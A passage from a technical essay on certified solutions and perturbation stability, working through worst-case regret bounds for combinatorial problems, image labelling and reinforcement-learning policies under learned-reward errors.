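A stable learned problem can also make the specified problem stable. *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances* (2021) uses the fact that a perturbation by up to α followed by one of up to β is a perturbation by up to αβ. So if the learned problem is 2-stable and the specified weights are up to 1.25 times larger, the specified problem is 1.6-stable. S is exactly optimal for the specified weights if the learned problem is stable for the larger of ρ₁ and ρ₂, or the larger of ρ₁ and ρ₂² when errors go both ways. Stability for ρ₁ makes S the learned optimum, and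 stability for ρ₂ (or ρ₂²) makes the learned optimum optimal for the specified weights too.

All of this requires non-negative weights. The first step works only if multiplying a weight by a factor above 1 cannot lower it, which is false for negative weights. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 and a penalty of −9, for a total of 1, and another has a single reward of 0.5. If the true penalty is 1.2 times as large, −10.8, the first plan is worth −0.8, which is not within any positive factor of the best available value, 0.5.

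For summaries, where each plan is a single output, adding a constant to every score makes them all positive without changing their order, but this doesn't help much. Suppose the scores are right to within 1, and we add 1,000. Each score could then be off by a factor of about 1.001 either way, so the combined factor is about 1.002. The regret bound multiplies the excess over 1, about 0.002, by a score of about 1,000. The result is about 2, which matches the 2ε bound already obtained from the largest error, since ε is 1 here.

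An algorithm can prove a value for ρ₁ from the learned weights alone, but it can't do so for ρ₂, which depends on the specified weights. Blum (2011), in *Why Do We Want a Good Ratio Anyway?*, addresses a similar gap in clustering by explicitly assuming that every solution within a factor c of the best formal value is close to the correct grouping. If the assumption fails, Blum suggests looking for other properties in a solution besides a nearly optimal value. This seems right for learned rewards too, since without some link between the learned and specified objectives, a better ρ₁ proves nothing about the specified one.

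Angelidakis and colleagues suggest using the certificate to look for errors. In their example, a program extracts claims from news articles, such as that a certain athlete won a gold medal, with a confidence score for each. An event has only one winner, so some claims exclude each other, and finding the most credible combination is an Independent Set problem. The user can gather more evidence on the claims whose weights the certificate raises. For plan B this would mean checking item 3, since B is a best plan only if that item is worth more than its score. But if the certificate raises only the weights of chosen items, it won't lead the user to a rejected item whose score is too low.

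### How to build a certified algorithm

The greedy algorithm for Independent Set is a simple case. It repeatedly takes the heaviest remaining vertex and deletes its neighbours. Let S be its output and T any other independent set. The algorithm deleted each vertex in T∖S when it took a neighbour that was at least as heavy. That neighbour is in S but not in T, because T is independent. If no vertex has more than d neighbours, taking a vertex in S∖T deletes at most d vertices in T∖S. Hence w(T∖S) ≤ d · w(S∖T), and the output is d-certified.

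Makarychev and Makarychev's general method starts with any solution and improves it repeatedly. In each round, a procedure must either find a better solution or show that the current one is ρ-certified, in which case the algorithm stops. Unlike in ordinary local search, the new solution may differ from the old one in any number of items.

The slack that ρ allows makes the procedure easier than finding the optimum. The algorithm must find an improvement only if another solution is better by more than a factor of ρ on the items that the two solutions do not share. If it starts from plan C with ρ = 4/3, it has to move, because A is better than C by a factor of 2 and B is better by a factor of 1.8. If it moves to B, it may stop there, because A is better than B by a factor of only 4/3. With ρ = 1.2, it would have to continue to A.

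To limit the number of rounds, the algorithm first rounds every weight up to a multiple of a small unit, so that each improvement gains at least one unit. The rounding loosens the guarantee by a further factor of 1 + ε. With m items whose weights differ by at most a factor r, there are at most 2m(r/ε + 1) rounds, or about two million for 100 items, r = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The running time is therefore polynomial only if the weights do not differ too widely, and Makarychev and Makarychev call it pseudo-polynomial.

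For Max Cut, changing the current split means moving some set X of vertices to the other side. A link switches between cut and uncut exactly when one of its ends is in X and the other is not. The loss is the total weight of the links that stop being cut, and the gain is the total weight of the links that become cut. Finding the X with the smallest ratio of loss to gain is a form of Sparsest Cut. If an algorithm finds a set whose ratio is within a factor α of the smallest, then either that ratio is below 1, so moving that set improves the split, or no X has a ratio below 1/α. In the second case, α times the loss is at least the gain for every X, so the current split is α-certified.

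With the Sparsest Cut algorithm available in 2020, α is of order √(log n) · log log n. The later algorithm of Chang and colleagues removes the log log n factor here too, though they do not state the result for certified solutions. *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) notes that the hardness results based on the Unique Games Conjecture cover this form of Sparsest Cut. If the conjecture holds, this construction, like a robust algorithm, cannot reach a constant factor unless P = NP.

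For Minimum Multiway Cut, the algorithm uses a linear program that allows fractional solutions. The items are the links that a solution keeps, so minimising the cut weight also maximises the weight of the items. The algorithm multiplies the weights of the current solution's items by ρ and solves the linear program. If no fractional solution beats the current one, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the fractional solution has a gain G larger than its loss L, and the algorithm randomly rounds it to an ordinary solution.

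The rounding must satisfy two conditions. If the fractional solution uses an item to the extent x, the rounded one must use it with probability at least x/α and leave it out with probability at most β(1 − x). The expected gain is then at least G/α and the expected loss at most βL. With ρ = αβ,

ρ · (expected gain) ≥ βG > βL ≥ expected loss.

At least one possible outcome of the rounding therefore has a loss smaller than ρ times its gain. The perturbed weights of the lost items include the extra factor ρ, so the gain exceeds the loss under the unperturbed weights, and the outcome is a real improvement. For k terminals, there is a rounding with αβ = 2 − 2/k, so the certified factor is 2 − 2/k plus an arbitrarily small amount.

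A user can also check this method's certificate with a linear program, because the solution is optimal for the perturbed problem even among fractional solutions. In general, confirming that a solution is optimal for the perturbed problem may be as hard as solving that problem.

For k-medians, ordinary local search gives certified solutions. The algorithm starts from any k centres and swaps up to r of them at a time whenever this lowers the total distance from points to their centres. When no swap helps, it divides the distance from each point to its own centre by a factor of 3 + O(1/r) and leaves the other distances unchanged. Makarychev and Makarychev prove that the clustering, a local optimum for the original distances, is a global optimum for the new ones, which need not satisfy the triangle inequality. Larger swaps bring the factor closer to 3, but the running time is exponential in r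 (Blum and Sharma, 2025, in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*). For points in Euclidean space of fixed dimension, a local search algorithm achieves a factor of 1 + ε.

Certified factors are often worse than the factors for easier goals, such as solving stable instances exactly or approximating the optimum. For k-medians, exact algorithms need a stability factor of only 2, and the best approximation algorithm in 2020 had a factor of about 2.73. For Multiway Cut, the certified factor nearly equals the stability factor, but plain approximation reached about 1.3 for any number of terminals. Angelidakis and colleagues report that several algorithms for stable instances, including the semidefinite program for Max Cut, are not certified. These algorithms may give no useful guarantee on unstable inputs, which certification covers.

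### Problems that resist certification

Minimum Vertex Cover, the task of choosing the lightest set of vertices that touches every edge, is easy to approximate within a factor of 2. But Makarychev and Makarychev show that, unless P = NP, no pseudo-polynomial algorithm for it is certified with a factor of order n^(1−δ), where n is the number of vertices, for any fixed δ > 0. With a million vertices and δ = 0.1, n^(1−δ) is about 250,000.

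The obstacle is that a ρ-certified algorithm must also approximate the complementary objective within a factor of ρ. For Vertex Cover, that objective is the total weight of the vertices left out of the cover. These vertices have no links between them, so the algorithm would approximate Independent Set, which is NP-hard for factors this large. The same limit applies to Set Cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with given sets of least total weight, because Vertex Cover is a special case of it.

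Another measure of a problem's hardness is how many links one must be free to add or remove to reach a nearby network where the problem is easy to solve exactly. Bonnet finds the two problems equally hard by this measure. When the question is whether a network with n vertices has a solution of a given size, the threshold is about n^(4/3) links for both.

Restricting the networks can remove the obstacle. For planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, Angelidakis and colleagues obtain a factor of 1 + ε for Independent Set when the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. A certificate applies to both objectives, so the same algorithm also certifies solutions to Vertex Cover on these networks.

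The hardness results also concern algorithms that must succeed on every input, but a developer who already has a solution S needs the factor only for S. This factor is the smallest ρ for which S is optimal after its own weights are multiplied by ρ. For shortest routes, the developer can find it with a few extra optimisations. For a hard problem, the developer can replace the exact optimisation with a linear or semidefinite relaxation. Any ρ at which S is optimal for the relaxation is a valid certified factor, though it may not be the smallest.

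## Measuring how far the solutions of perturbed problems differ

Two solutions of almost equal value can have nothing else in common, so a certified factor does not measure how closely a solution resembles the best one. A group at MIT and Northwestern University measured this resemblance on computer vision problems with up to 166,000 pixels. Their work is the most developed attempt to compute such certificates on real data.

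In these problems, a program gives every pixel of an image one of k labels. In object segmentation, the labels are kinds of object. In stereo vision, the program receives two photographs taken from slightly different positions, and the labels are distances from the camera. Each pixel u has a label cost c(u, i) for each label i, which is low if the label fits what the pixel looks like. Each pair of neighbouring pixels is joined by an edge with a weight w(u, v). A labelling *cuts* the edge if it gives the two pixels different labels, and it then pays the weight. The cost of a labelling x is

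C(x) = Σ c(u, x(u)) over all pixels + Σ w(u, v) over all edges that x cuts,

and the task is to make it as small as possible. The weights favour labellings with few boundaries. With three or more labels, finding the cheapest labelling is NP-hard.

The *α-expansion* algorithm, which Boykov, Veksler and Zabih published in 2001, starts from any labelling and picks a label α. In one move, any set of pixels may switch to α while the others keep their labels. There are exponentially many such sets, but a minimum-cut algorithm finds the best one quickly. The algorithm tries each label in turn and stops when no move lowers the cost.

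In the worst case, α-expansion returns a labelling with twice the optimal objective value. This is a weak guarantee, because real stereo problems have labellings within that factor that agree with the optimum on fewer than 1% of the pixels. The algorithm usually does far better. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Graph cuts always find a global optimum for Potts models*, report that an exact solver needed over four hours on a stereo image called venus, while α-expansion took less than ten seconds and agreed with the exact labelling on over 99% of the pixels.

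### Every output is optimal for a nearby problem

Their explanation starts from a theorem about any labelling x at which α-expansion stops. If we double the weight of every edge that x does not cut, and leave the other weights and all the label costs unchanged, then x is an optimal labelling for the new problem. α-expansion therefore always returns a certified solution, where the certificate changes edge weights by at most a factor of 2.

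*Optimality of Approximate Inference Algorithms on Stable Instances* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2017) gives a four-pixel example in which an algorithm's output is optimal for a perturbed problem but differs from the original optimum at every pixel. The pixels form a row, and the edges between them have weights 4, 3 and 3. An edge is cut when its two pixels take different labels, which adds its weight to the total penalty. The first pixel has a penalty of 2 for label 1 and none for labels 2 and 3. The second can take labels 1 or 2 without penalty, the third 1 or 3, and the fourth 2 or 3. Any other label adds 100. The best labelling is 2, 2, 3, 3, which cuts only the middle edge and has a total penalty of 3. If α-expansion starts with label 2 everywhere, it moves to 1, 1, 1, 2, which has a total penalty of 2 + 3 = 5, and stops. Doubling the weights of the two edges that this output leaves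 uncut raises the penalty of 2, 2, 3, 3 to 6, while the output's penalty stays at 5, which is now optimal.

To prove this, suppose that some labelling y had a lower cost than x after the doubling. For each label α, consider the move that switches to α exactly the pixels that y labels α, and add up the changes in the original cost over all k moves.

- Each pixel receives its label from y in exactly one move, so the changes in label costs add up to the difference between y and x.
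- An edge that x cuts and y does not is repaired in one of the moves, which saves its weight.
- An edge that y cuts and x does not can become cut in at most two moves, one for each end. It adds at most twice its weight, which is its weight after the doubling.

Together, the moves therefore lower the original cost by at least as much as replacing x with y lowers the cost in the new problem. At least one of the moves must lower the original cost, so the algorithm would not have stopped at x.

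Doubling some weights was equivalent to halving the others in the four-item example, but it isn't here because the label costs stay fixed. Lang and colleagues prove that α-expansion finds the exact optimum if that solution stays optimal when any subset of the edge weights is doubled. A linear program that allows fractional labels finds the optimum if it stays optimal when any subset is halved. The four-pixel problem meets the halving condition, but α-expansion still misses its optimum.

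### Bounding the worst solution

Let x̂ be the optimal labelling for the given objective, and let S be the set of labellings that are optimal after each edge weight is multiplied by some factor between 1 and 2, which can differ between edges. By the theorem, S contains every output of α-expansion. If the given objective is learned, and its only error is that edge weights are too low by factors of at most 2, S also contains the optimum of the specified objective. A bound on how far labellings in S can be from x̂ therefore limits both the algorithm's error and the effect of this kind of error in the objective.

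Lang and colleagues cannot list S, so they search it with an optimisation program. A labelling x belongs to S exactly when it is optimal for its own most favourable perturbation, which doubles the weights of the edges it leaves uncut. The program enforces this condition using linear programming duality. A *dual solution* is a list of numbers that satisfies certain linear inequalities and gives a lower bound on the cost of every labelling. If that bound equals the cost of x, then x is optimal. The program searches for a labelling together with a dual solution that proves it optimal, and picks the labelling that differs from x̂ on the most pixels.

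All the conditions are linear except the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1. The perturbed weight of an edge is w if x cuts it and 2w if not, which is a linear function of the variable that records the cut. Keeping the 0-or-1 requirement gives an exact answer, but the program was too large for the solvers available. Allowing fractions makes it an ordinary linear program, whose answer can be too high but never too low. Lang and colleagues then added constraints over 10 to 20 rounds to exclude some of the fractional solutions. On the image tsukuba, this lowered the bound from 38% of the pixels to 29%.

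They compared the results with a naive bound, which admits every labelling whose cost is within the older guarantee for α-expansion.

| Image | Task | Pixels that can differ from x̂ | Naive bound | Largest difference found | Cost relative to x̂ | Naive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tsukuba | stereo | 29.0% | 82.1% | – | 1.213 | 1.228 |
| venus | stereo | 37.5% | 70.3% | – | 1.199 | 1.268 |
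| plastic | stereo | 37.3% | 77.9% | – | 1.073 | 1.095 |
| road | segmentation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% | 1.031 | 1.036 |
| bikes | segmentation | 14.6% | 22.9% | 8.2% | 1.027 | 1.030 |
| car | segmentation | 8.1% | 22.5% | 7.4% | 1.019 | 1.047 |

For the car image, α-expansion's solution can differ from the optimum in at most about 5,500 of the 68,160 pixels (8%), wherever it starts. One starting point leads to a solution that differs in 7.4% of pixels, so this bound is nearly exact. The paper reports no such check for the stereo images, where the true worst case could be well below the bound.

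The naive bound is loose because it allows labellings that no perturbation makes optimal. Suppose two pixels have no usable label in common, so every labelling cuts the edge between them. If giving each pixel its second-best label raises the objective only slightly, the resulting labelling is within the older guarantee, and the naive bound is 100%. But changing the weight of an edge that every labelling cuts cannot affect which labelling is optimal, so the correct bound is zero.

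The improvement is large for the number of pixels and small for the cost. For a learned objective, the cost matters more, because regret is a difference in value. Let C′ be the specified cost, with edge weights between 1 and 2 times the given ones, and let x′ be its optimum. Write B(x̂) for the total given weight of the edges that x̂ cuts. No weight shrinks, and only the cut edges can add to the cost of x̂, so

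C′(x̂) − C′(x′) ≤ C(x̂) + B(x̂) − C(x′) ≤ B(x̂).

The last step holds because x̂ minimizes C over all labellings. The paper does not draw this conclusion, but its naive cost ratio is 1 + B(x̂)/C(x̂), so the last column provides the numbers needed. The regret of x̂ is at most 4.7% of its given cost for car and 26.8% for venus. Anyone who has x̂ can compute this bound by adding up the cut edges, without solving the linear program.

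### Which parts of the objective were learned

The stereo objectives have hand-set weights. For the three segmentation images, Lang and colleagues describe both the label costs and the edge weights as learned from data. Their earlier paper on stable blocks, described below, used segmentation models from the same benchmark but gives fixed constants for the edge weights. Both papers describe the label costs as learned, and the perturbations leave those costs unchanged. A segmentation model that confuses wet road with water has wrong label costs, so these certificates do not cover its error.

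The bounds are tighter for the learned objectives than for the hand-set ones. Lang and colleagues ask whether learning favours objectives whose optimum barely moves, and suggest adding a training term that rewards this. Such a term would make the learned optimum more stable, but it wouldn't make it more correct. Three images of each kind are too few to show whether learning has this effect, especially since the two groups also differ in task. A much larger test is possible, because the segmentation models come from a benchmark for which Kappes, Batra and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparative Study of Modern Inference Techniques*, ran 32 methods on 2,453 problems.

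### Distance to the ground truth

All the percentages in the table measure distance to x̂, the optimum of the given objective. Segmentation aims to match the real objects in the photograph, the *ground truth*, and x̂ often does not match them. *Efficient Energy Minimization for Enforcing Statistics* (2013) attributes this to misspecified models, whose most probable labelling is not the desired one. In *Comparison of Graph Cuts with Belief Propagation for Stereo*, Tappen and Freeman (2003) ran both algorithms on identical stereo objectives. Graph cuts found labellings with lower objective values, but these were not necessarily closer to the ground truth. The stereo images in the table use Tappen and Freeman's model.

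If x̂ differs from the ground truth on 20% of the pixels in the car image, then by the triangle inequality every member of S differs from the ground truth on at most 28.1%. Bounding this distance directly could give a tighter limit. Lang and colleagues point out that their program can measure distance to a known ground truth instead of to x̂, but they report no such results. Someone would have to label the image by hand first, and the bound would apply only to that image.

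We could also use a hand-labelled image to test the error set, by doubling the weights of the edges that the ground truth leaves uncut and solving the problem again. If the ground truth is still not optimal, no edge factors between 1 and 2 can explain the model's mistakes on this image, and the error set is too small. The same test would work for a learned reward on any task whose best output is known, and it seems more useful than another certificate about x̂.

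### Stable parts of unstable problems

When an objective is stable, S contains only x̂ and every distance is zero. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Block Stability for MAP Inference*, found that practical problems are rarely, if ever, stable. Their check halves the weights of the edges that the optimum leaves uncut, which is the worst case for that optimum. It then searches for the most different labelling whose objective value is no higher than the optimum's. On one stereo image, the optima before and after a perturbation agreed on over 95% of the pixels, and many regions did not change.

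This led them to look for stable *blocks*, sets of pixels that are stable when separated from the rest of the image. Pixels on the edge of a block also depend on their neighbours outside it, so the method first uses a dual solution for the whole image to adjust the edge pixels' label costs. Without this adjustment, the idea fails in a three-pixel counterexample where each pixel on its own has a clear best label, but the linear program assigns half of one label and half of another to every pixel. With it, the linear program provably agrees with the optimum on every stable block whose own best labelling matches that optimum.

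The search starts with the interior of each labelled region as a block. It repeatedly runs the stability check, moves pixels whose labels change into a boundary block, and tries to form new blocks from the boundary pixels whose labels do not change. After 50 rounds on road, bikes and car, the largest blocks seemed to coincide with objects in the photograph. Stereo images had fewer pixels in large blocks, possibly because the researchers had to at least halve their resolution. Road also had many single-pixel blocks, but these are not evidence of stability, because any pixel that the dual solution labels correctly and without a tie forms such a block.

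Block stability explains why an algorithm finds the optimum on part of an image. It does not guarantee that this part would keep its labels if weights elsewhere were wrong, because those errors would change the adjusted costs at the block's edge. A form of weak stability in the 2017 paper does guarantee this. It requires every labelling that differs from the optimum on a given region to be worse than the optimum under every allowed perturbation. α-expansion then recovers the optimum on that region, whatever happens outside it.

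### Recovering the optimum of a corrupted objective

The results so far describe what would change if the given objective were perturbed. *Beyond Perturbation Stability* (Lang, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the given objective C as a corrupted version of a clean objective C*, which nobody observes. The program minimises C, and the question is how close its solution comes to x*, the optimum of C*. A developer with a learned reward is in the same position, with C* corresponding to the specified reward and C to the learned one.

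The theorem first requires the clean objective to be stable with some margin ψ. The optimum x* must remain cheaper than every labelling that one expansion move can reach from it, even after any edge weights fall by up to half and any label costs rise by up to ψ. This is weaker than ordinary stability, which compares x* with all labellings, and minimum cuts can check it quickly once x* is known. Under this condition, every labelling x satisfies

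number of pixels where x differs from x* ≤ (C*(x) − C*(x*)) / ψ.

Each wrong pixel therefore costs at least ψ on average. The numerator is the regret of x under the clean objective.

Let D be the largest difference between C and C* on any labelling, including fractional ones. If x̂ minimises C, its regret under C* is at most 2D, by the same argument that gave 2ε for summaries. It follows that x̂ is wrong on at most 2D/ψ pixels. Lang and colleagues state this result for the solution of the linear program, but it also holds for an exact optimum.

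The regret bound of 2D holds without stability. Stability is needed only to infer from low regret that the labellings are similar, which matters for images but not for a developer who wants a high return. For a learned reward, the useful part of the theorem is therefore its bound on D.

That bound assumes that each label cost and edge weight has an independent random error with mean zero, and that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with a given standard deviation. Such errors mostly cancel on a labelling chosen in advance, but the optimiser chooses its labelling after the noise is added and can favour one whose errors lower its apparent cost. The proof covers this by considering all 2^(nk) ways to switch the k labels on or off at n pixels. A large total error is so unlikely for each one that the sum of these probabilities is still small.

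When only the label costs are noisy, with standard deviation σ, the fraction of wrong pixels is, with high probability, at most

2ckσ/ψ, where c is slightly above 0.83.

With five labels this bound is about 8.3σ/ψ, so guaranteeing 90% correct pixels requires σ below about ψ/83. If no label cost is off by more than σ, simple counting gives a tighter bound. A labelling uses one label cost per pixel, so D is at most nσ and the fraction of wrong pixels is at most 2σ/ψ, whether or not the errors are random. Independence helps most with noisy edge weights in dense networks, where the errors on a pixel's d edges partly cancel and the bound grows with √d instead of d. It helps less in an image grid, where a pixel has only about four neighbours.

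To see whether real problems could be corrupted versions of stable ones, Lang and colleagues searched for the stable objective nearest to the original for each of three stereo images, with ψ = 1. They had to change 4.9% of the label costs and 2.3% of the edge weights for tsukuba, 1.2% and 2.1% for cones, and 22.5% and 1.3% for venus. The finding is how few changes were enough, since some stable objective always exists: one can double the weights of the uncut edges and lower the costs of the chosen labels by ψ.

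From these objectives they derived bounds of 2.1% to 5.2% on how far the linear program's solution could be from the exact optimum, while the true figures were 0.16% to 0.27%. But they got these bounds by evaluating that solution under the clean objective, which amounts to measuring its regret directly. Bounds that use only the difference between the two objectives were much weaker, at 48.8% for tsukuba and 28.2% for cones. They also constructed each clean objective to have the same optimum as the observed one, so the experiment supports the explanation of why the linear program works so well but can't show that a corrupted objective yields an independently correct answer.

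A learned reward is unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions on the noise. The theorem relies on thousands of small independent errors cancelling out, but a reward model computes every score with the same network, so many outputs can share one error, as the goblin answers did. Shared errors don't cancel, even in the image problem. If the cost of one label is too low by b at each of n pixels, the total cost of the labelling that uses it everywhere is too low by nb, so the error per pixel stays at b however large the image is.

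## How stable an optimal policy is when rewards change

In the image problems, each edge weight counts at most once in the objective value of a labelling. But a policy can collect the same reward at every step, so an error in one entry of the learned reward counts every time the policy collects that reward.

Suppose a task has two states and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The policy stays in state 0 and earns 1 per step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Leaving would earn 0.5 once and then 1.02 per step forever in state 1, for a return of 0.5 + 0.9 · 1.02/(1 − 0.9) = 9.68. Staying is therefore optimal by 0.32. If these are learned rewards, how wrong can they be before leaving becomes better?

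### The rewards for which a policy is optimal

The *advantage* A(s, a) of an action is the change in return, counted from state s onwards, if the policy takes action a once and then carries on as before. Write V(s) for the policy's return from state s. Then

A(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

Leaving has an advantage of 9.68 − 10 = −0.32. The actions that a deterministic policy already takes have an advantage of zero.

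A policy is optimal from every state exactly when no action has a positive advantage. If some action has one, the policy can improve by taking it. For the converse, compare the policy with any rival. Let a third policy copy the rival for the first t steps and the original afterwards. Raising t by one changes the return by γᵗ times the expected advantage of the rival's action at step t. Adding up these changes over all t gives

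(η′ − η)·R = Σₛ,ₐ η′(s, a) A(s, a),

where η′ is the rival's occupancy measure. If no advantage is positive, the sum cannot be positive either, so the rival is no better. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a version of this identity for tasks that end at a goal. There, the regret of a policy is the expected sum, over its steps, of how much worse each chosen action is than the best one.

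So a task with ten states and four actions requires checking 30 inequalities rather than comparing a million policies. In Max Cut, by contrast, a split can pass every check on single vertices and still not be the best.

V is a linear function of the reward, and so is each advantage. Ng and Russell characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal by these linear conditions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The set is a cone. If a policy is optimal for a reward, it is also optimal for any positive multiple of it, and if it is optimal for two rewards, it is optimal for their sum. In the two-state task there is only one condition,

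10 · R(0, stay) ≥ R(0, leave) + 9 · R(1).

Ng and Russell wanted to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, which a large cone makes harder because too many rewards explain the same policy, including the reward that is zero everywhere. A large cone is useful for a certificate, though, because the policy is optimal if the specified reward lies anywhere in it.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) rewrites the optimality conditions as inequalities in the change of reward, which give the exact region around the learned reward where the policy stays optimal. The regions of different policies divide up the space of allowed rewards. The algorithm moves from one region to the next to list every policy that is optimal for some allowed reward.

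### The distance to the edge of the cone

Let dₛₐ be the vector of changes in discounted visits when the policy starts in s, takes action a once and then continues as before. The advantage is the inner product of this vector with the reward, dₛₐ·R̂. For leaving, the vector's entries are −10 for staying, +1 for leaving and +9 for state 1.

Suppose that no reward is wrong by more than ε. The error that most favours action a raises every reward whose visits increase by ε, and lowers every reward whose visits decrease by ε. This adds ε‖dₛₐ‖₁ to the advantage, where ‖dₛₐ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The policy stays optimal as long as no advantage rises above zero, so its stability radius is

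min over s and a of |A(s, a)| / ‖dₛₐ‖₁,

where a ranges over the actions that the policy does not take. In the example, the radius is 0.32/20 = 0.016. Staying is certain to be optimal only if the learned rewards are right to within 0.016.

A rival that takes action a every time it is in s, rather than just once, multiplies the lead and the change in visits by the same number, so the ratio is unchanged. Rivals that deviate in several states can do no better, by the identity above and the triangle inequality. All this assumes that any state can be the starting state. If the policy never reaches some state, it may choose badly there without lowering its return, and the formula can then underestimate the radius but never overestimate it.

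We can find the radius by testing each inequality against its own worst error, even though a policy, unlike the four-item example, has no single worst perturbation.

Oh and Kim point out that their conditions amount to sensitivity analysis of a linear program, which standard solvers provide, but only for one action's reward at a time. In the two-state task, when only one reward changes, staying remains optimal if the reward for staying falls by up to 0.032, the reward in state 1 rises by up to about 0.036, or the reward for leaving rises by up to 0.32. Each limit is at least twice the radius. If the true rewards are 0.97 for staying, 0.8 for leaving and 1.05 in state 1, each error is within its limit, but leaving is worth 10.25 and staying only 9.7.

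A long horizon can greatly shrink the radius. If state 1 in the example instead earns 1 per step, the same as staying, then leaving reduces reward by 0.5 immediately and leaves later rewards unchanged, whatever γ is. Leaving also replaces every later visit to state 0 with a visit to state 1, so the change in visits adds up to 2/(1 − γ). The single loss of 0.5 therefore has to outweigh a possible error at every later step, and the radius is only (1 − γ)/4. That is 0.025 for γ = 0.9, 0.0025 for γ = 0.99 and 0.00025 for γ = 0.999.

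This happens only if the two paths stay apart. At the earlier fork, both roads lead to the same state after one step, so only two visits change and the radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15 for every discount factor.

Longer summaries do not shrink the radius either, because only the finished text receives a reward. For a single post, the radius is half the difference in reward between the best and second-best summaries, so near-ties make it close to zero.

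### Regret beyond the radius

Once the error exceeds the radius, we can no longer prove that the policy is optimal, but we can still limit how much it loses. Fix a rival with occupancy measure η′. The worst error adds ε to each reward that the rival collects more often and subtracts ε from each reward that it collects less often. Its lead under R* is then ε‖η′ − η‖₁ minus the policy's lead under R̂. Hence

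worst-case regret = max over η′ in Ω of [ε‖η′ − η‖₁ − (η − η′)·R̂].

The maximum is never negative, since choosing η′ = η gives zero.

In the two-state task, the worst-case regret is max(0, 20ε − 0.32). With ε = 0.05 it is 0.68, while the general bound 2ε/(1 − γ) gives 1.0. The error that produces this regret changes the rewards to 0.95 per step for staying, 0.55 for leaving, and 1.07 per step in state 1, so staying returns 9.5 and leaving returns 10.18. With ε = 0.02, the worst-case regret is 0.08 and the general bound is 0.4. The policy can stop being optimal once ε exceeds 0.016, but its worst-case regret rises gradually from zero.

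The improvement over the general bound depends on the task. When the paths separate completely, as here, the improvement is at most the lead of 0.32, which matters less as ε grows. At the fork with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the worst-case regret is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, while the general bound is 40.

The formula also applies to policies that are not optimal for R̂, including stochastic ones. Some rival policies then have a higher return under R̂, and for those the formula adds the difference in return instead of subtracting it. This matters because training usually stops short of the optimum.

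For summaries of a single post, the worst-case regret of the highest-scoring summary is 2ε minus its lead over the runner-up. When the top summaries nearly tie, the refined formula therefore barely improves on 2ε. This is because the error set allows one summary's score to be too high by ε while a nearly identical summary's score is too low by ε. If the developers can justify a narrower set, in which the errors on two such summaries differ by at most 0.1, then that pair can contribute at most 0.1 to the regret. Summaries that differ a lot from the chosen one could still contribute 2ε minus its lead over them, but that lead may be substantial.

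### Computing the worst case

Computing the radius takes one ratio per state and action, but the worst-case regret is harder to compute. The expression in brackets is convex in η′, so its maximum is at a corner of Ω, where the rival is a deterministic policy. There can be many local maxima among the corners, so a method that moves from corner to better corner can stop at one that is not the global maximum.

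Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, solve the problem for any set of rewards described by linear inequalities. They treat it as a game in which an adversary chooses both the reward and the rival. The objective multiplies these two unknowns, so the problem is not a linear program. They rewrite it with a variable for each state and action that is 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. An integer-programming solver then finds the exact worst case, but the solver's running time grows so fast that they consider this feasible only for small tasks.

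Dropping the 0-or-1 requirement makes the search much faster. Regan and Boutilier report that the resulting errors on random tasks were small and did not grow with the number of states. But they use the relaxed program only to pick a reward, and then compute the policy's regret for that reward. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case regret, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

The identity for advantages supplies a cheap upper bound, which is not in their paper. With error Δ, the advantage of an action is A(s, a) + dₛₐ·Δ, which is at most A(s, a) + ε‖dₛₐ‖₁. The rival's lead is therefore at most

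Σₛ,ₐ η′(s, a) [A(s, a) + ε‖dₛₐ‖₁].

This is the rival's return under a new reward, the expression in brackets. Solving one ordinary decision process with that reward gives an upper bound on the worst-case regret. In the two-state task the bound is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, which is exact. The bound is zero whenever ε is within the stability radius.

The bound is loose when a rival deviates several times in a row. Suppose that state 1 has a second action leading to a state 2, and that the rival leaves state 0 and then takes this action. The sum counts 20 changed visits for the first deviation and 0.9 · 20 = 18 for the second, although the rival's visits differ from the policy's by only 20 in total. It treats the reward for remaining in state 1 as too low when the rival arrives and as too high when the rival moves on. Regan and Boutilier rejected a stage-by-stage calculation of minimax regret because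 it likewise lets the adversary set the rewards independently at each stage. The extra pessimism is safe for a certificate, and when the result exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), the user can use the general bound instead.

To get closer to the exact answer, the search can be limited to policies that are optimal for some allowed reward, since the worst rival is always one of them. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier) builds a list of these policies one at a time and keeps a bound on how much return a missing policy could add. On small random tasks, this bound fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies. Adding it to the regret computed from the list gives a safe upper bound. The running time of Oh and Kim's method grows only in proportion to the length of the full list, but this does not help much because the full list is usually enormous.

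Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain, and gave efficient algorithms for favourable cases. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Both results are about choosing a policy, so they do not settle how hard it is to compute the worst-case regret of an already trained policy when only the rewards are uncertain.

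#### Which rewards are worth checking

The vector of changed visits also shows where better information about the reward would help most. In the two-state task with ε = 0.05, if the designers confirm that staying earns at least 1, the worst-case regret falls from 0.68 to 0.18. If they instead confirm that leaving earns at most 0.5, it falls only to 0.63, because the policy could collect the reward for leaving only once.

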